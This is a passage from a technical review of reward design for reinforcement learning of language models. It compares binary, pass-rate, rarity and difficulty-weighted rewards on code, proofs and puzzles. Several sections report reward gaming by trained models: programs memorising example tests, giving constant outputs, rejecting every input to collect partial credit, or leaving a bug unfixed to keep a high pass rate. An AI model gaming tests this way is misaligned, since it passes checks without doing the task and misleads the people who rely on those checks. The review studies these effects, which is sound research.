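and the value of a small increase in p is proportional to k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, this is about 7.5 at a success rate of 1 percent and 0.06 at 50 percent. For ordinary accuracy it is 1 at every success rate. The best-of-eight objective thus puts most of its weight on problems the model rarely solves and has almost no interest in making a coin flip reliable.

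This objective gives a noisy signal because only one output per group can have a nonzero advantage. Risk-sensitive training is less extreme. Instead of the average reward, it maximizes

(1/β) · log(average of e^(βr))

where r is an output's reward and β sets how strongly high rewards dominate. When β is close to zero, this is the average reward. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward the model can produce. The advantage within a group is

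A_i = (1/β) · (e^(βr_i) / m − 1), where m is the group's average of e^(βr)

With β = 10, the best of the eight programs gets an advantage of +0.46, the 80-percent program gets +0.11, and the others get between −0.07 and −0.10. As β grows, only the best program keeps a positive advantage, and the ratio of its advantage to each other program's approaches 7 to −1. Winner-take-all gives the same ratio, so it is the extreme case of risk-sensitive training.

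Lin and colleagues included a risk-sensitive version of GRPO in their contest experiments. Compared with raw scores, it barely changed Qwen's rating (904 against 903) but raised GLM's from 886 to 916. Winner-take-all did better for Qwen and equally well for GLM. The contests are an awkward test of the method because a suitable β depends on the scale of the scores, which varies from problem to problem. Lin and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the risk-sensitive design. One of them, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026), instead uses it to continue training a model on the very problem it has to solve, where only the best solution it finds matters.

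The same is true whenever someone can generate many outputs, check them reliably and keep one, as in designing an algorithm, searching for a fast program or proving a theorem. It is not true of a chat assistant that gives each user one answer, because a brilliant answer to one person does not make up for a bad answer to another. Rewarding only the top-ranked output is also risky when the checker makes mistakes. The highest-scoring of many outputs is more likely than a typical one to have got its score through an error, and rewarding it alone would train the model to reproduce that error.

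Theorem proving is the clearest case for the best-of-k goal, because a proof checker accepts only complete and valid proofs. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in the formal language Lean, using a binary reward and 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. On 200 held-out theorems, ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 through pass@16. But with several hundred attempts per theorem, the trained model solved fewer than the starting model.

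He and colleagues attributed this to training reinforcing some correct proofs more than others. They ranked each theorem's correct proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked whether training had raised that probability. It usually rose for proofs that were already likely, but almost never for the rarest ones. The binary reward is the same for every correct proof, so the preference for common proofs must come from how training applies it.

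Their remedy makes the reward for a correct proof depend on its rarity:

reward = correctness × (1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G)

Rank 1 is the most probable output in the group. In a group of 32 attempts, a correct proof earns between 0.76 and 1, with the least probable earning the most, and an incorrect proof always earns 0. Groups whose proofs are all correct or all incorrect still produce no update, because the method skips them before it applies the adjustment.

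The rarity reward substantially improved pass@k for large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. During one pass through the training theorems, the starting model solved 7,707 of them within 32 attempts, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 8,023 with the rarity reward. He and colleagues also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which had not improved pass@k much by itself. Making two updates from each batch instead of one, with the stronger penalty but no rarity reward, brought the total to 8,008. The first update makes the common proofs likely enough to reach GRPO's limit on a single step, so the second update acts on the rare ones. Changing the optimizer's settings therefore produced much of the rarity reward's gain, though it slowed training.

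## Code generation experiments with partial credit for passed tests

Programming problems usually come with dozens of tests, so a pass-rate reward can be computed from the same test results as a binary reward. Li and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of the two and found that partial credit did not reliably improve the final model. Other researchers have found gains, some with a nearly plain pass rate and others only after changing how much each test counts.

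### Changing only the reward

Li and colleagues trained on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode and tested on 403 newer ones. Training ran for 768 updates, or about 14 passes through the training set. For each update, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems. Each batch was used for only one update, so GRPO's limit on step size never took effect. They kept every setting except the reward the same. Two of the three starting models, the DeepSeek distill and Qwen3-4B, already reasoned at length before answering, while the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did not.

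| Starting model | Algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward had an early lead under GRPO that later faded, and under RLOO the lead was smaller from the start. A plausible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the differences between partly correct programs when no program in the group is fully correct.

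By the end of training, pass@1 was about the same with binary reward and partial credit in three of the four comparisons, and 2.2 points lower with partial credit in the fourth. Pass@16 was lower with partial credit in all four. Each gap is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. In the first comparison, the binary-reward run solved 15 test problems that the partial-credit run missed, and missed 8 that the partial-credit run solved. If each of these 23 problems had been equally likely to favor either run, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The agreement between the four comparisons is stronger evidence than any one of them, although they all use the same test problems.

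The two rewards also led to success on nearly the same problems. With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, both runs solved the same 2,650 training problems at least once in 16 attempts, and both failed on the same 774. Only 97 problems, or 3 percent, were solved by just one run, with 52 solved by one and 45 by the other. Partial credit therefore did not make a new class of problems solvable. The agreement is less striking than it sounds, though, because the starting model may already have solved many of these problems. Two binary runs with different random seeds would also disagree on some problems.

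Li and colleagues tried two refinements on the same model. The first gave harder tests more weight. It sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard by the success rates of three models, including the starting model. This reached 40.4 percent on pass@1 and 55.3 percent on pass@16, no better than with the plain pass-rate reward. The second refinement used the pass-rate reward for 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6 and 57.8 percent, almost the same as with the binary reward alone.

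The two-stage run suggests that early partial credit did not permanently lower pass@16. Either the model had not yet lost any variety after 256 updates, or it recovered once the reward changed. The head start also brought no lasting benefit. A similar schedule succeeded in the DELTA experiments, on problems that the model almost never solved at first. Here, by contrast, the binary reward provided ample signal, since the model trained on it could solve about three-quarters of the training problems by the end.

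These experiments cover models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, one mix of contest-style problems, and algorithms without a critic (PPO's second network). They use a fixed number of updates, without tuning the settings separately for each reward. A longer run, or a learning rate chosen for the pass-rate reward, could change the ranking.

*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off with a larger model. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps under each reward, discarding groups of answers that all received the same reward. The pass-rate reward cut the amount of discarded data to a third. But the model trained with the pass-rate reward finished 2 percent lower on LiveCodeBench, and its answers grew longer more slowly during training. Mistral kept the binary reward.

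### Where the extra signal points

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that partial credit adds little information because programs tend to pass or fail all their tests together. In the groups from a pass-rate run that had at least two different rewards, 47.2 percent of the programs passed some tests but not all. More than three-quarters of these groups contained at least three different rewards.

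They then examined the direction of the updates. From an early checkpoint of a pass-rate run, they took 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs was fully correct. The binary reward teaches nothing in this situation, so partial credit should have its greatest advantage here. For each problem, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct program y*. Li and colleagues made one small GRPO update from the model's own 16 programs and measured

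Δ = log π_after(y* | x) − log π_before(y* | x)

A positive Δ means that the update made the correct program more likely. The values clustered near zero. When the group also included a rewritten version of the correct program with a reward of 1, Δ shifted upward under both rewards. The probe can therefore detect a useful update, although this is an easy test because the rewritten program closely resembles the original, whose probability was measured.

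The near-zero result for y* doesn't rule out that an update made another correct solution more likely, since most problems have many. Small effects could also add up over hundreds of updates. Because the binary reward produces no update in these groups, the probe helps explain why partial credit gained so little, but not why pass@16 ended up lower.

Li and colleagues repeated the probe on 20 of the problems, updating on one program at a time, to see why the updates were so weak. In many groups, updating on some programs raised the probability of the correct solution, while updating on others lowered it. These effects largely cancelled when all 16 programs contributed to the same update.

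One example is a problem that gives the program a matrix and asks it to replace each entry with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the entries together once, then divided the product by each entry in turn. This method needs the full product, because an entry that shares a factor with 12345 (3 × 5 × 823) can't be reliably divided out of a remainder. The full product of a large matrix is enormous, and the program ran out of time. It still passed 84 percent of the tests and earned a high advantage.

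A second program was closer to a correct solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, so training made it less likely. It needs only a repair, while the first program needs a different method, such as multiplying the product of the entries before each position by the product of the entries after it, taking remainders along the way. The pass rate therefore ranks the two programs in the wrong order for a learner that has to find a complete solution.

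To estimate how common this is, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare every failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and easy to fix, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, exploited patterns in the tests or was too slow. In 57.4 percent of the 392 problems, training reinforced at least one harmful program while penalizing at least one helpful one. In 36.5 percent of the 318 problems with both kinds of program, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

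The 57.4 percent figure is the highest obtained across the different judges and instructions, and the lowest is 21.5 percent. Changing only the judge to GPT-5.4 reduced the figure to 23.0 percent. The 36.5 percent figure was steadier, ranging from 28.8 to 37.4 percent. The first measure is also easy to satisfy because it requires only one program of each kind among 16. The "harmful" label reflects a judgment about the program, not a measured effect on learning. For example, a slow but valid method might be a useful first step towards a fast one.

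### Giving hard tests more weight

A program can reach a high pass rate by passing many easy tests. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a released 7-billion-parameter model, describes a reward that counters this by making hard tests worth more. The reward is modeled on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for solving parts of a problem. Xiaomi had several models attempt each problem and sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how often the models' programs passed them.

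The reward has a strict version and a soft version. Suppose the easy, medium and hard levels are worth 20, 30 and 50 points, and a program passes all the easy tests and half the tests in each of the other two levels. The strict version awards a level's points only if the program passes every test in that level and in all easier ones, so the program gets 20. The soft version divides each level's points equally among its tests, so the program gets 20 + 15 + 25 = 60.

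The finished model scored 57.8 percent on LiveCodeBench v5, up from 52.3 percent before reinforcement learning. The reward's contribution to this gain cannot be isolated, because the training also included mathematics and a method for skipping uniform groups. Li and colleagues modelled their difficulty weights on this reward but had to guess some details that Xiaomi had not published.

Weighting tests by difficulty may not be enough when easy tests vastly outnumber hard ones, a problem that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call cardinality bias in *Beyond Binary*. Before training, they measured how often Qwen3-8B's programs passed each test in TACO, a collection of programming problems. On 53 percent of the problems, more than 90 percent of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80 percent of the programs passed each one.

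The effect on training follows from the advantage. Let p_ij be 1 if program i passes test j and 0 otherwise, let ρ_j be the share of programs in the group that pass the test, and let w_j be the test's weight. Without division by the standard deviation,

A_i = Σ_j w_j (p_ij − ρ_j)

Tests that every program passes or every program fails add nothing to this sum. Tests that nearly every program passes cause the problem, because a program that fails many of them can lose more than it gains from passing a few hard tests that the others fail.

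The method that Wang and colleagues propose, VeRPO, sets the weights by

w_j = e^(−2ρ_j) / n_j, where n_j = Σ_k e^(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2s²)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass. The denominator n_j is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so a hundred equally easy tests together get about as much weight as one such test would get alone. The number s, which is half the standard deviation of the tests' pass rates, controls what counts as similar. VeRPO recalculates the weights for every group, so a test loses weight as the model learns to pass it.

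Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 easy tests, which 95 percent of programs pass, and 10 hard tests, which 20 percent pass.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Reward with difficulty weights only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Reward with calibrated weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Difficulty weights make each hard test worth about 4.5 times as much as an easy one, but program A still scores higher because it passes more tests. The calibrated reward reverses the order. This is an improvement only if progress on hard tests better predicts a full solution, which isn't obvious for a program that fails half the easy ones. The case for the calibration therefore depends on how well the trained models perform.

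### Does the calibration work?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems with several rewards. In the main experiments, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. The full VeRPO reward adds a binary reward for eventually solving the problem, reduced by about 5 percent for each attempt used. The table shows the share of problems the trained models solved.

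| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.2% | 30.3% |
| Calibrated weights | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| VeRPO's binary part alone | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Raw pass rate plus binary part | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| Calibrated weights plus binary part (VeRPO) | 40.4% | 33.1% |

Rewarding the raw pass rate did worse than ordinary GRPO on both benchmarks, as in most of the earlier comparisons. Calibrated partial credit did better than GRPO, even without an extra reward for full correctness. So the outcome depends heavily on which partial successes earn credit.

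VeRPO gained 8.8 points on Codeforces, but only part of that gain came from partial credit. The binary part of its reward alone gained about 3 points, through changes such as the preference for solving a problem in fewer attempts. Adding calibrated partial credit to the binary part gained another 5.8 points, while adding the raw pass rate instead gained 1.1.

The raw pass rate was thus harmful by itself but mildly helpful when added to a binary reward. One reason could be that the sum gives a larger bonus for passing every test. A program that passes 90 percent of its tests earns 0.9, while a fully correct one earns almost 2. In the earlier choice between a safe program and a risky one, the risky program becomes worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds a little under 0.5, instead of 0.9.

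VeRPO's average lead over binary GRPO across six benchmarks was 1.3 points when the model trained and answered with only one attempt per problem, compared with 3.1 points with several attempts. Li and colleagues studied single attempts, so the 1.3-point lead is the relevant comparison, and the two studies conflict less than the Codeforces result suggests.

VeRPO's learning curves offer more support for a higher ceiling. On Codeforces, the VeRPO and binary runs scored about the same for the first 50 steps. VeRPO pulled ahead from around step 80 and reached about 40 percent, while the binary run leveled off at about 34 percent. A higher ceiling would produce a late gap like this, but Wang and colleagues did not fit a curve to either run, and the binary run may have started improving again with more training. The advantage was similar with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which averaged 55.9 percent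 with VeRPO and 52.3 percent with GRPO.

VeRPO also produced fewer groups with uniform rewards, which provide no learning signal. These made up 60 to 70 percent of groups under the binary reward, but less than 25 percent for most of training under VeRPO. Using the raw pass rate as the reward also made uniform groups substantially less common but produced a worse model, so the number of usable groups is a poor predictor of the final result.

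### Gains without calibration

In two other studies, simple forms of partial credit beat the binary reward. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports 61.0 percent on LiveCodeBench v5 with a pass-rate reward and 59.2 percent with a binary one. Both runs started from a checkpoint already trained with some reinforcement learning. The pass-rate run also had a higher average reward during training, but this is weak evidence of an advantage, because a pass-rate reward gives any partly correct program more than a binary one does.

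In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain with a slightly different reward. They run the tests in order and reward a program with the fraction of tests it passes before its first failure. A program that fails only the third of ten tests therefore gets 0.2, although its pass rate is 0.9. A second version squares this fraction, which lowers that program's reward to 0.04 and makes the last few tests add the most to the reward.

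The experiments trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B on 4,500 contest problems and a similar number of prompts that asked the model to improve one of its own earlier programs. Each benchmark score is an average over 16 runs.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Binary | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Share of tests before the first failure | 68.2% | 59.9% |
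| The same share, squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Like adding a binary reward, squaring the partial-credit reward could help by widening the gap between nearly correct and correct programs. A program that passes 90 percent of the tests before failing would get 0.81 instead of 0.9. But squaring doesn't remove the incentive to write slow programs. If the matrix program timed out after passing the first 84 percent of its tests, it would still get 0.71.

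The run with binary rewards barely improved on the starting model and had probably not reached its plateau. With 32 prompts per batch, one pass through the data takes only about 270 updates. If training was short, the advantage of partial credit could be an early lead like the one that faded in the longer runs of Li and colleagues. The experiment does show that partial credit can be much better within a given training budget.

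Faulty tests may also explain the conflicting results. *X-Coder* (2026) describes training on synthetic problems in which 5.27 percent of the tests have the wrong expected answer. If these errors are independent, about two thirds of problems with 20 tests have at least one faulty test (1 − 0.9473²⁰ ≈ 0.66). On those problems, a correct program would get zero under a binary reward but only a slightly lower score under a pass-rate reward. Training compares programs within a group that are all run on the same tests, which cancels part of this shift, but not the part caused by errors that favour one kind of solution over another.

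This advantage should be smaller where people have checked the tests carefully. In the LeetCode portion of the data that Li and colleagues used, known solutions had passed every test. No experiment has compared the two rewards while varying the share of faulty tests, so the idea that test quality explains some of the disagreement is still a guess.

Partial credit could also encourage models to write programs that memorize the example tests. *X-Coder* reports a manual check of 700 programs from a model trained with a pass-rate reward. Of these, 56 contained memorized inputs or outputs, and another four gave a constant or similarly trivial guess. Only one of these 60 programs passed the hidden tests, and it also contained a proper solution, so the tricks did not inflate the benchmark score. There is no matching check of a model trained on a binary reward, so it is unclear whether partial credit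 made these tricks more common.

### Repairing existing software

The problem with easy tests becomes severe when a model has to fix a bug in an existing project. Most of the project's tests check features that already work, and only a few check the fix. If 95 of 100 tests pass at the start, a model that changes nothing earns a pass-rate reward of 0.95, and any attempted fix risks lowering it.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 4,455 such tasks. With the raw pass rate as the reward, the model's score fell below its starting level and stayed there, so they stopped the run at step 50. Difficulty weights fixed before training led to the same result. On a common set of repairs, the pass-rate reward's average penalty for breaking something was 3.7 times its average reward for progress. Late in the pass-rate run, 58 percent of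 the positive advantage went to repairs that left the pass rate unchanged.

To fix this, they group tests that pass and fail on exactly the same repairs, since such tests probably check the same behaviour. Each group counts once, with a weight proportional to the share of distinct repairs that fail it. Repairs with identical test results count as one. Tests that every repair passes get no weight.

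One task from pandas, a data-analysis library, had nine tests. Three checked for the same kind of warning, one checked which names the library exposed, and one checked that an existing function still worked. The other four passed on every repair. One repair passed the warning tests but failed the names and existing-function tests, for a pass rate of 7/9. Another failed the warning tests but passed everything else, for 6/9. When the tests were grouped by behaviour, the first repair earned 0.375 for one correct behaviour and the second earned 0.625 for two.

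The table shows the share of tasks the models solved in one attempt on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The balanced pass rate is the harmonic mean of the pass rates on tests of old and new behaviour, so a model that does nothing gets no credit.

| Reward | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Binary | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Balanced pass rate | 34.5% | 16.9% |
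| VeRPO, adapted to this task | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Grouped tests | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| Grouped tests, with credit for intermediate versions | 38.3% | 20.2% |

On Verified, the grouped reward's lead of 1.2 points over the binary reward is too small to be reliable. Xu and colleagues trained each model only once, and the binary run's score varied between 30.4 and 35.0 percent in the last part of training. Most of the full method's gain on Verified came from scoring intermediate versions of a repair, a form of process reward. On Pro, nearly all of the gain came from grouping the tests.

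VeRPO scored 3 points higher than the binary reward on Pro but no higher on Verified, where it scored slightly lower when the model had eight attempts (55.4 against 56.8 percent). The grouped reward reached 57.8 percent with eight attempts even without credit for intermediate versions, so partial credit does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

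## Experiments on tasks the model almost never solves at first

Partial credit should matter most on tasks where a binary reward has no successes to reinforce. It has made a large difference in some experiments on such tasks and none in others.

### Puzzles in an unfamiliar language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems sorted into families. The problems in a family come from one template and need roughly the same method. The main experiments use Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. A factory can remove the colour at the front of the tape and send the robot down a route that depends on that colour, or it can add a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so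 the model could not have seen either in its earlier training.

In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, and reject all others. There are 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none in 128 attempts. Stronger models could manage these puzzles, and Sun and colleagues class the family as easy based on the average scores of four popular models.

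They trained with GRPO, sampling 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles at every step, and compared three reward schedules.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass-rate throughout | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with fully correct programs below 0.01% |
| Pass-rate as a warm-up, then binary | Fully correct programs below 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

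After the two-stage schedule, the model solved all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for abrupt success long after training seems to have stalled.

Before training, one program the model wrote for the blue-red-red-red puzzle rejected a robot at the first colour that did not fit, so the program could find the sequence only at the start of a tape. After training, the model wrote a program that went back to a suitable earlier point in the search and continued. The same method works for any sequence, which may be why success spread through the whole family at once.

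The pass-rate reward probably levelled off because a program can score well by rejecting every robot without searching its tape, which passes every test whose tape lacks the sequence. The binary reward gives such a program no reward, so the switch removed the incentive to keep producing it.

### How much the warm-up contributed

A model that fails 128 times per puzzle may still have a small chance of success. If the test covered all 100 test puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times, but its success rate could still have been as high as 0.02 percent. Training sampled 768 programs per step, so at that rate the binary run would have produced a success about every six steps. A much longer binary run might then have started improving on its own, as some of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs did with a larger budget. If the true rate was a hundred times lower, a longer run would have had no practical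 chance of working.

It is also unclear how much the warm-up improved the model. Sun and colleagues put the rate of full success under the pass-rate reward below 0.01 percent in one passage and below 1 percent in another. At 0.01 percent, the model would have started the binary phase with one success every 13 steps, so a wait of 450 steps would be unsurprising. The wait would be harder to explain if the rate were 1 percent, because the phase would then have started with nearly eight successes per step.

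The jump does not require partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained the same model with only a binary reward on 6,000 problems about simulating bouncing balls, some of which it could already solve. Performance stayed flat for a long stretch, then jumped to 70 percent around step 200. On REGEX, another Manufactoria family with a small but nonzero starting success rate, a 100-step warm-up made learning faster and steadier than the binary reward alone. One REGEX run collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the task.

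Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, also showed the jump on HAS. The published settings use a single random seed, so the training time before the jump could vary a lot between runs. Repeating the experiments takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end GPUs.

Sun and colleagues also tried to make the jump happen sooner. They saved successful programs and included up to three of them in the group whenever the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach full accuracy. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also led to an earlier jump, but made training less stable. The model often kept its original wrong solution even after seeing the failures.

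### A curriculum in place of partial credit

Training on easier puzzles can serve the same purpose as the warm-up, depending on which puzzles are used. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on 350 puzzles from three basic families, then on either 560 REGEX puzzles or 535 from a family called COMPR, and finally on HAS. Although REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, the model nearly mastered HAS after REGEX, while its success rate on HAS stayed low after COMPR.

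REGEX puzzles involve checking whether a tape matches a pattern, which is close to searching it for a sequence. COMPR puzzles involve reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. Difficulty alone therefore does not make a puzzle family a good stepping stone. A pass-rate reward has the practical advantage of not requiring a search for a related puzzle family first.

The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder family in which the factory must put a sequence such as blue-red at the front of the tape. The pass rate rose a little, then levelled off, and no program passed all its tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that success depends on the model's capacity and the family's difficulty.

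The rules of the game suggest a more specific reason. A factory can add colours only to the end of a tape. To put blue-red at the front of a red and blue tape, it can add a yellow marker at the end, add blue-red after the marker, rotate the tape by moving the original colours from front to back one at a time, and then remove the marker. A program that only adds blue-red to the end gives the right result for an empty tape or one that already reads blue-red. It can earn some credit without the rotation that most tapes require, and more practice at adding colours to the end does not lead to that rotation.

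### Rare answers and absent ones

Clay and colleagues controlled the starting success rate more directly. In one task, the model had to produce a particular 14-word film quotation. The binary reward required the exact words, with a deduction for extra text. The graded reward was

reward = 1 − D/n

where D is the edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the output into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer of the two. The table shows how often four unmodified models produced the quotation before and after training.

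| Model | Before | After binary reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Clay and colleagues found that the graded reward helped models that initially produced the quotation in 0.3 to 0.5 percent of samples. Qwen3-8B, which never produced it in 10,000 samples, learned nothing, and neither did any of the four models after being trained to avoid it. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's argument that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that has almost no probability in the starting model.

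The form of the reward may be part of the problem. The quotation is 68 characters long, so an output of 680 characters can earn at most 0.1, even if it contains the whole quotation. A model that writes long replies would get almost the same reward for all of them.

The edit-distance reward also gives the model little incentive to turn a nearly correct quotation into an exact one, because a single wrong letter lowers the reward by less than 0.02. In models that Clay and colleagues had first trained to produce the quotation fairly often, the binary reward led to more exact matches than the edit-distance reward. Switching to a binary reward after a warm-up, as in the HAS experiment, avoids this problem.

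Their second task was the competition problem on which the model reached 92 percent accuracy with step-by-step credit and 10 percent with a binary reward. The goal is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation, and the answer is 117. A judging model checked each solution for five intermediate steps, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The values rise because equal credit for each step could encourage the model to stop after the easy ones. The correct answer earned 1, and 118, the result of counting one pair twice, earned 0.6. There was a penalty of 0.3 for repeating steps without making progress and 0.5 for leaving out the required answer format.

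The starting model already solved this problem 3.9 percent of the time, so success was rare but not absent. Qwen2-7B started with a slightly lower success rate on the quotation but still learned it almost perfectly from the binary reward. A low starting rate therefore does not reliably predict that training with a binary reward will stall.

After Clay and colleagues trained the model to avoid the correct answer, step-by-step credit raised its average reward to about 0.6, but the model never produced the correct answer in 128 samples. They take this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is the most that a wrong answer can earn, so the model may have learned only to earn partial credit. The result is weak evidence about ordinary hard problems, because models aren't usually trained against the correct answer first.

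### Mazes and harder puzzles in video

A starting success rate of a few percent can also be too low for a binary reward. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a 5-billion-parameter video model that had already learned to imitate videos of visual puzzles being solved. They trained it to solve puzzles by generating such videos, using a version of GRPO with 16 videos per puzzle, and tested it on 1,000 new puzzles of each type.

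| Puzzle | After imitation | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | Not reported | 6.1% |

In FlowFree, the player joins pairs of coloured points with paths that fill a grid without crossing. In the graded reward, 35 percent of the weight was for leaving the given points in place, 30 percent for making each colour a connected region, 20 percent for filling the grid and 15 percent for valid paths between the points. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, half the reward was for the boxes' final positions and half for legal moves. The maze reward multiplied a score for connecting start and goal by a score for respecting the walls, so a video had to do well on both to earn a high reward.

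The binary and graded rewards performed equally well on mazes. On FlowFree, the success rate never rose above 2.6 percent in 1,000 steps with the binary reward, but it more than tripled with the graded reward. Five more passes of imitation training left the FlowFree success rate at 2.5 percent, so not just any extra training would have produced this gain.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the binary run's failure to a lack of successes in each group. The average success rate of 2.4 percent does not fully explain this lack. If every puzzle had that chance of success, about a third of groups of 16 would contain at least one success (1 − 0.976¹⁶ ≈ 0.32). Successes were probably concentrated on a few easy puzzles, with a success rate of practically zero on many others, so most groups had none.

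The graded reward gave partial credit, which got learning started on FlowFree, but the model still failed on more than nine in ten puzzles, far from its complete mastery of HAS. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues did not test a switch to the binary reward.

### Unsolved problems in ordinary training

Most training mixes problems of many kinds and difficulties, and the hardest tend to stay unsolved. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tracked its performance on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Questions were classed as hard if the starting model failed all 32 attempts. The rest were split into a medium group, with an average starting accuracy of 3.8 percent, and an easy group, with 22.7 percent.

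Overall accuracy rose mostly because the model became reliable on questions it could already solve fairly often. At the end of training, most of the hard questions still had no correct answer in 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer, and proposes a training method called Never Give Up for the hard problems. The result agrees with Fan's finding that GRPO did not change the share of problems with no correct answer in 16 attempts.

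Training on easier problems can make a model worse at hard ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics strengthens correct solutions that are already likely and suppresses those that are unlikely at first. It also reports that concentrating training on problems with a low chance of success improved pass@k.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the slow progress to hard problems needing changes in the model's internal representations, which take far more training steps than becoming more consistent on easy problems. Training only on hard problems steadily raised pass@128 on those the starting model could not solve, while GRPO on the full dataset did not bring a comparable gain. However, the model trained only on hard problems gradually forgot easier ones, so its overall pass@128 fell and did not reflect its progress on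 the hard ones.

Partial credit is not always necessary for such progress. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, rewarding only the final outcome was enough on a synthetic task with five levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the starting model found practically no complete solutions within 1,024 attempts, but the trained model reliably found one within 16. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers improved performance faster than reinforcement learning at first, but those gains levelled off while reinforcement learning kept improving performance. The paper's curves average three runs with different random seeds.

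### Learning from groups with no correct answer

A binary reward gives no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, even though the wrong answers may differ in useful ways. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics problems and recorded when unsolved problems became solved. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 64 answers was correct.

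Within a few steps of one checkpoint, an average of 120 previously unsolved training problems became solved, while 116 stopped being solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 64, it has a 37 percent chance of failing all of 64 attempts, so the problem can appear to change between solved and unsolved while the model stays the same.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues then compared failed answers to problems the model soon solved with failed answers to problems it didn't. When the model was soon to solve a problem, it was more uncertain near the beginning of its failed answers, spreading its probability over more possible next words. The researchers measured this by dividing the average uncertainty over the first fifth of the answer by the average over the whole answer.

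The training method, NAPO, applies this ratio whenever all the answers in a group are wrong. It rescales the group's ratios to between 0 and 1 and uses their negatives as advantages, so the answer with the most early uncertainty gets −1 and the one with the least gets 0. The rationale for penalizing the most promising failures hardest is that the model still had other options where it was uncertain, so a penalty is more likely to redirect it.

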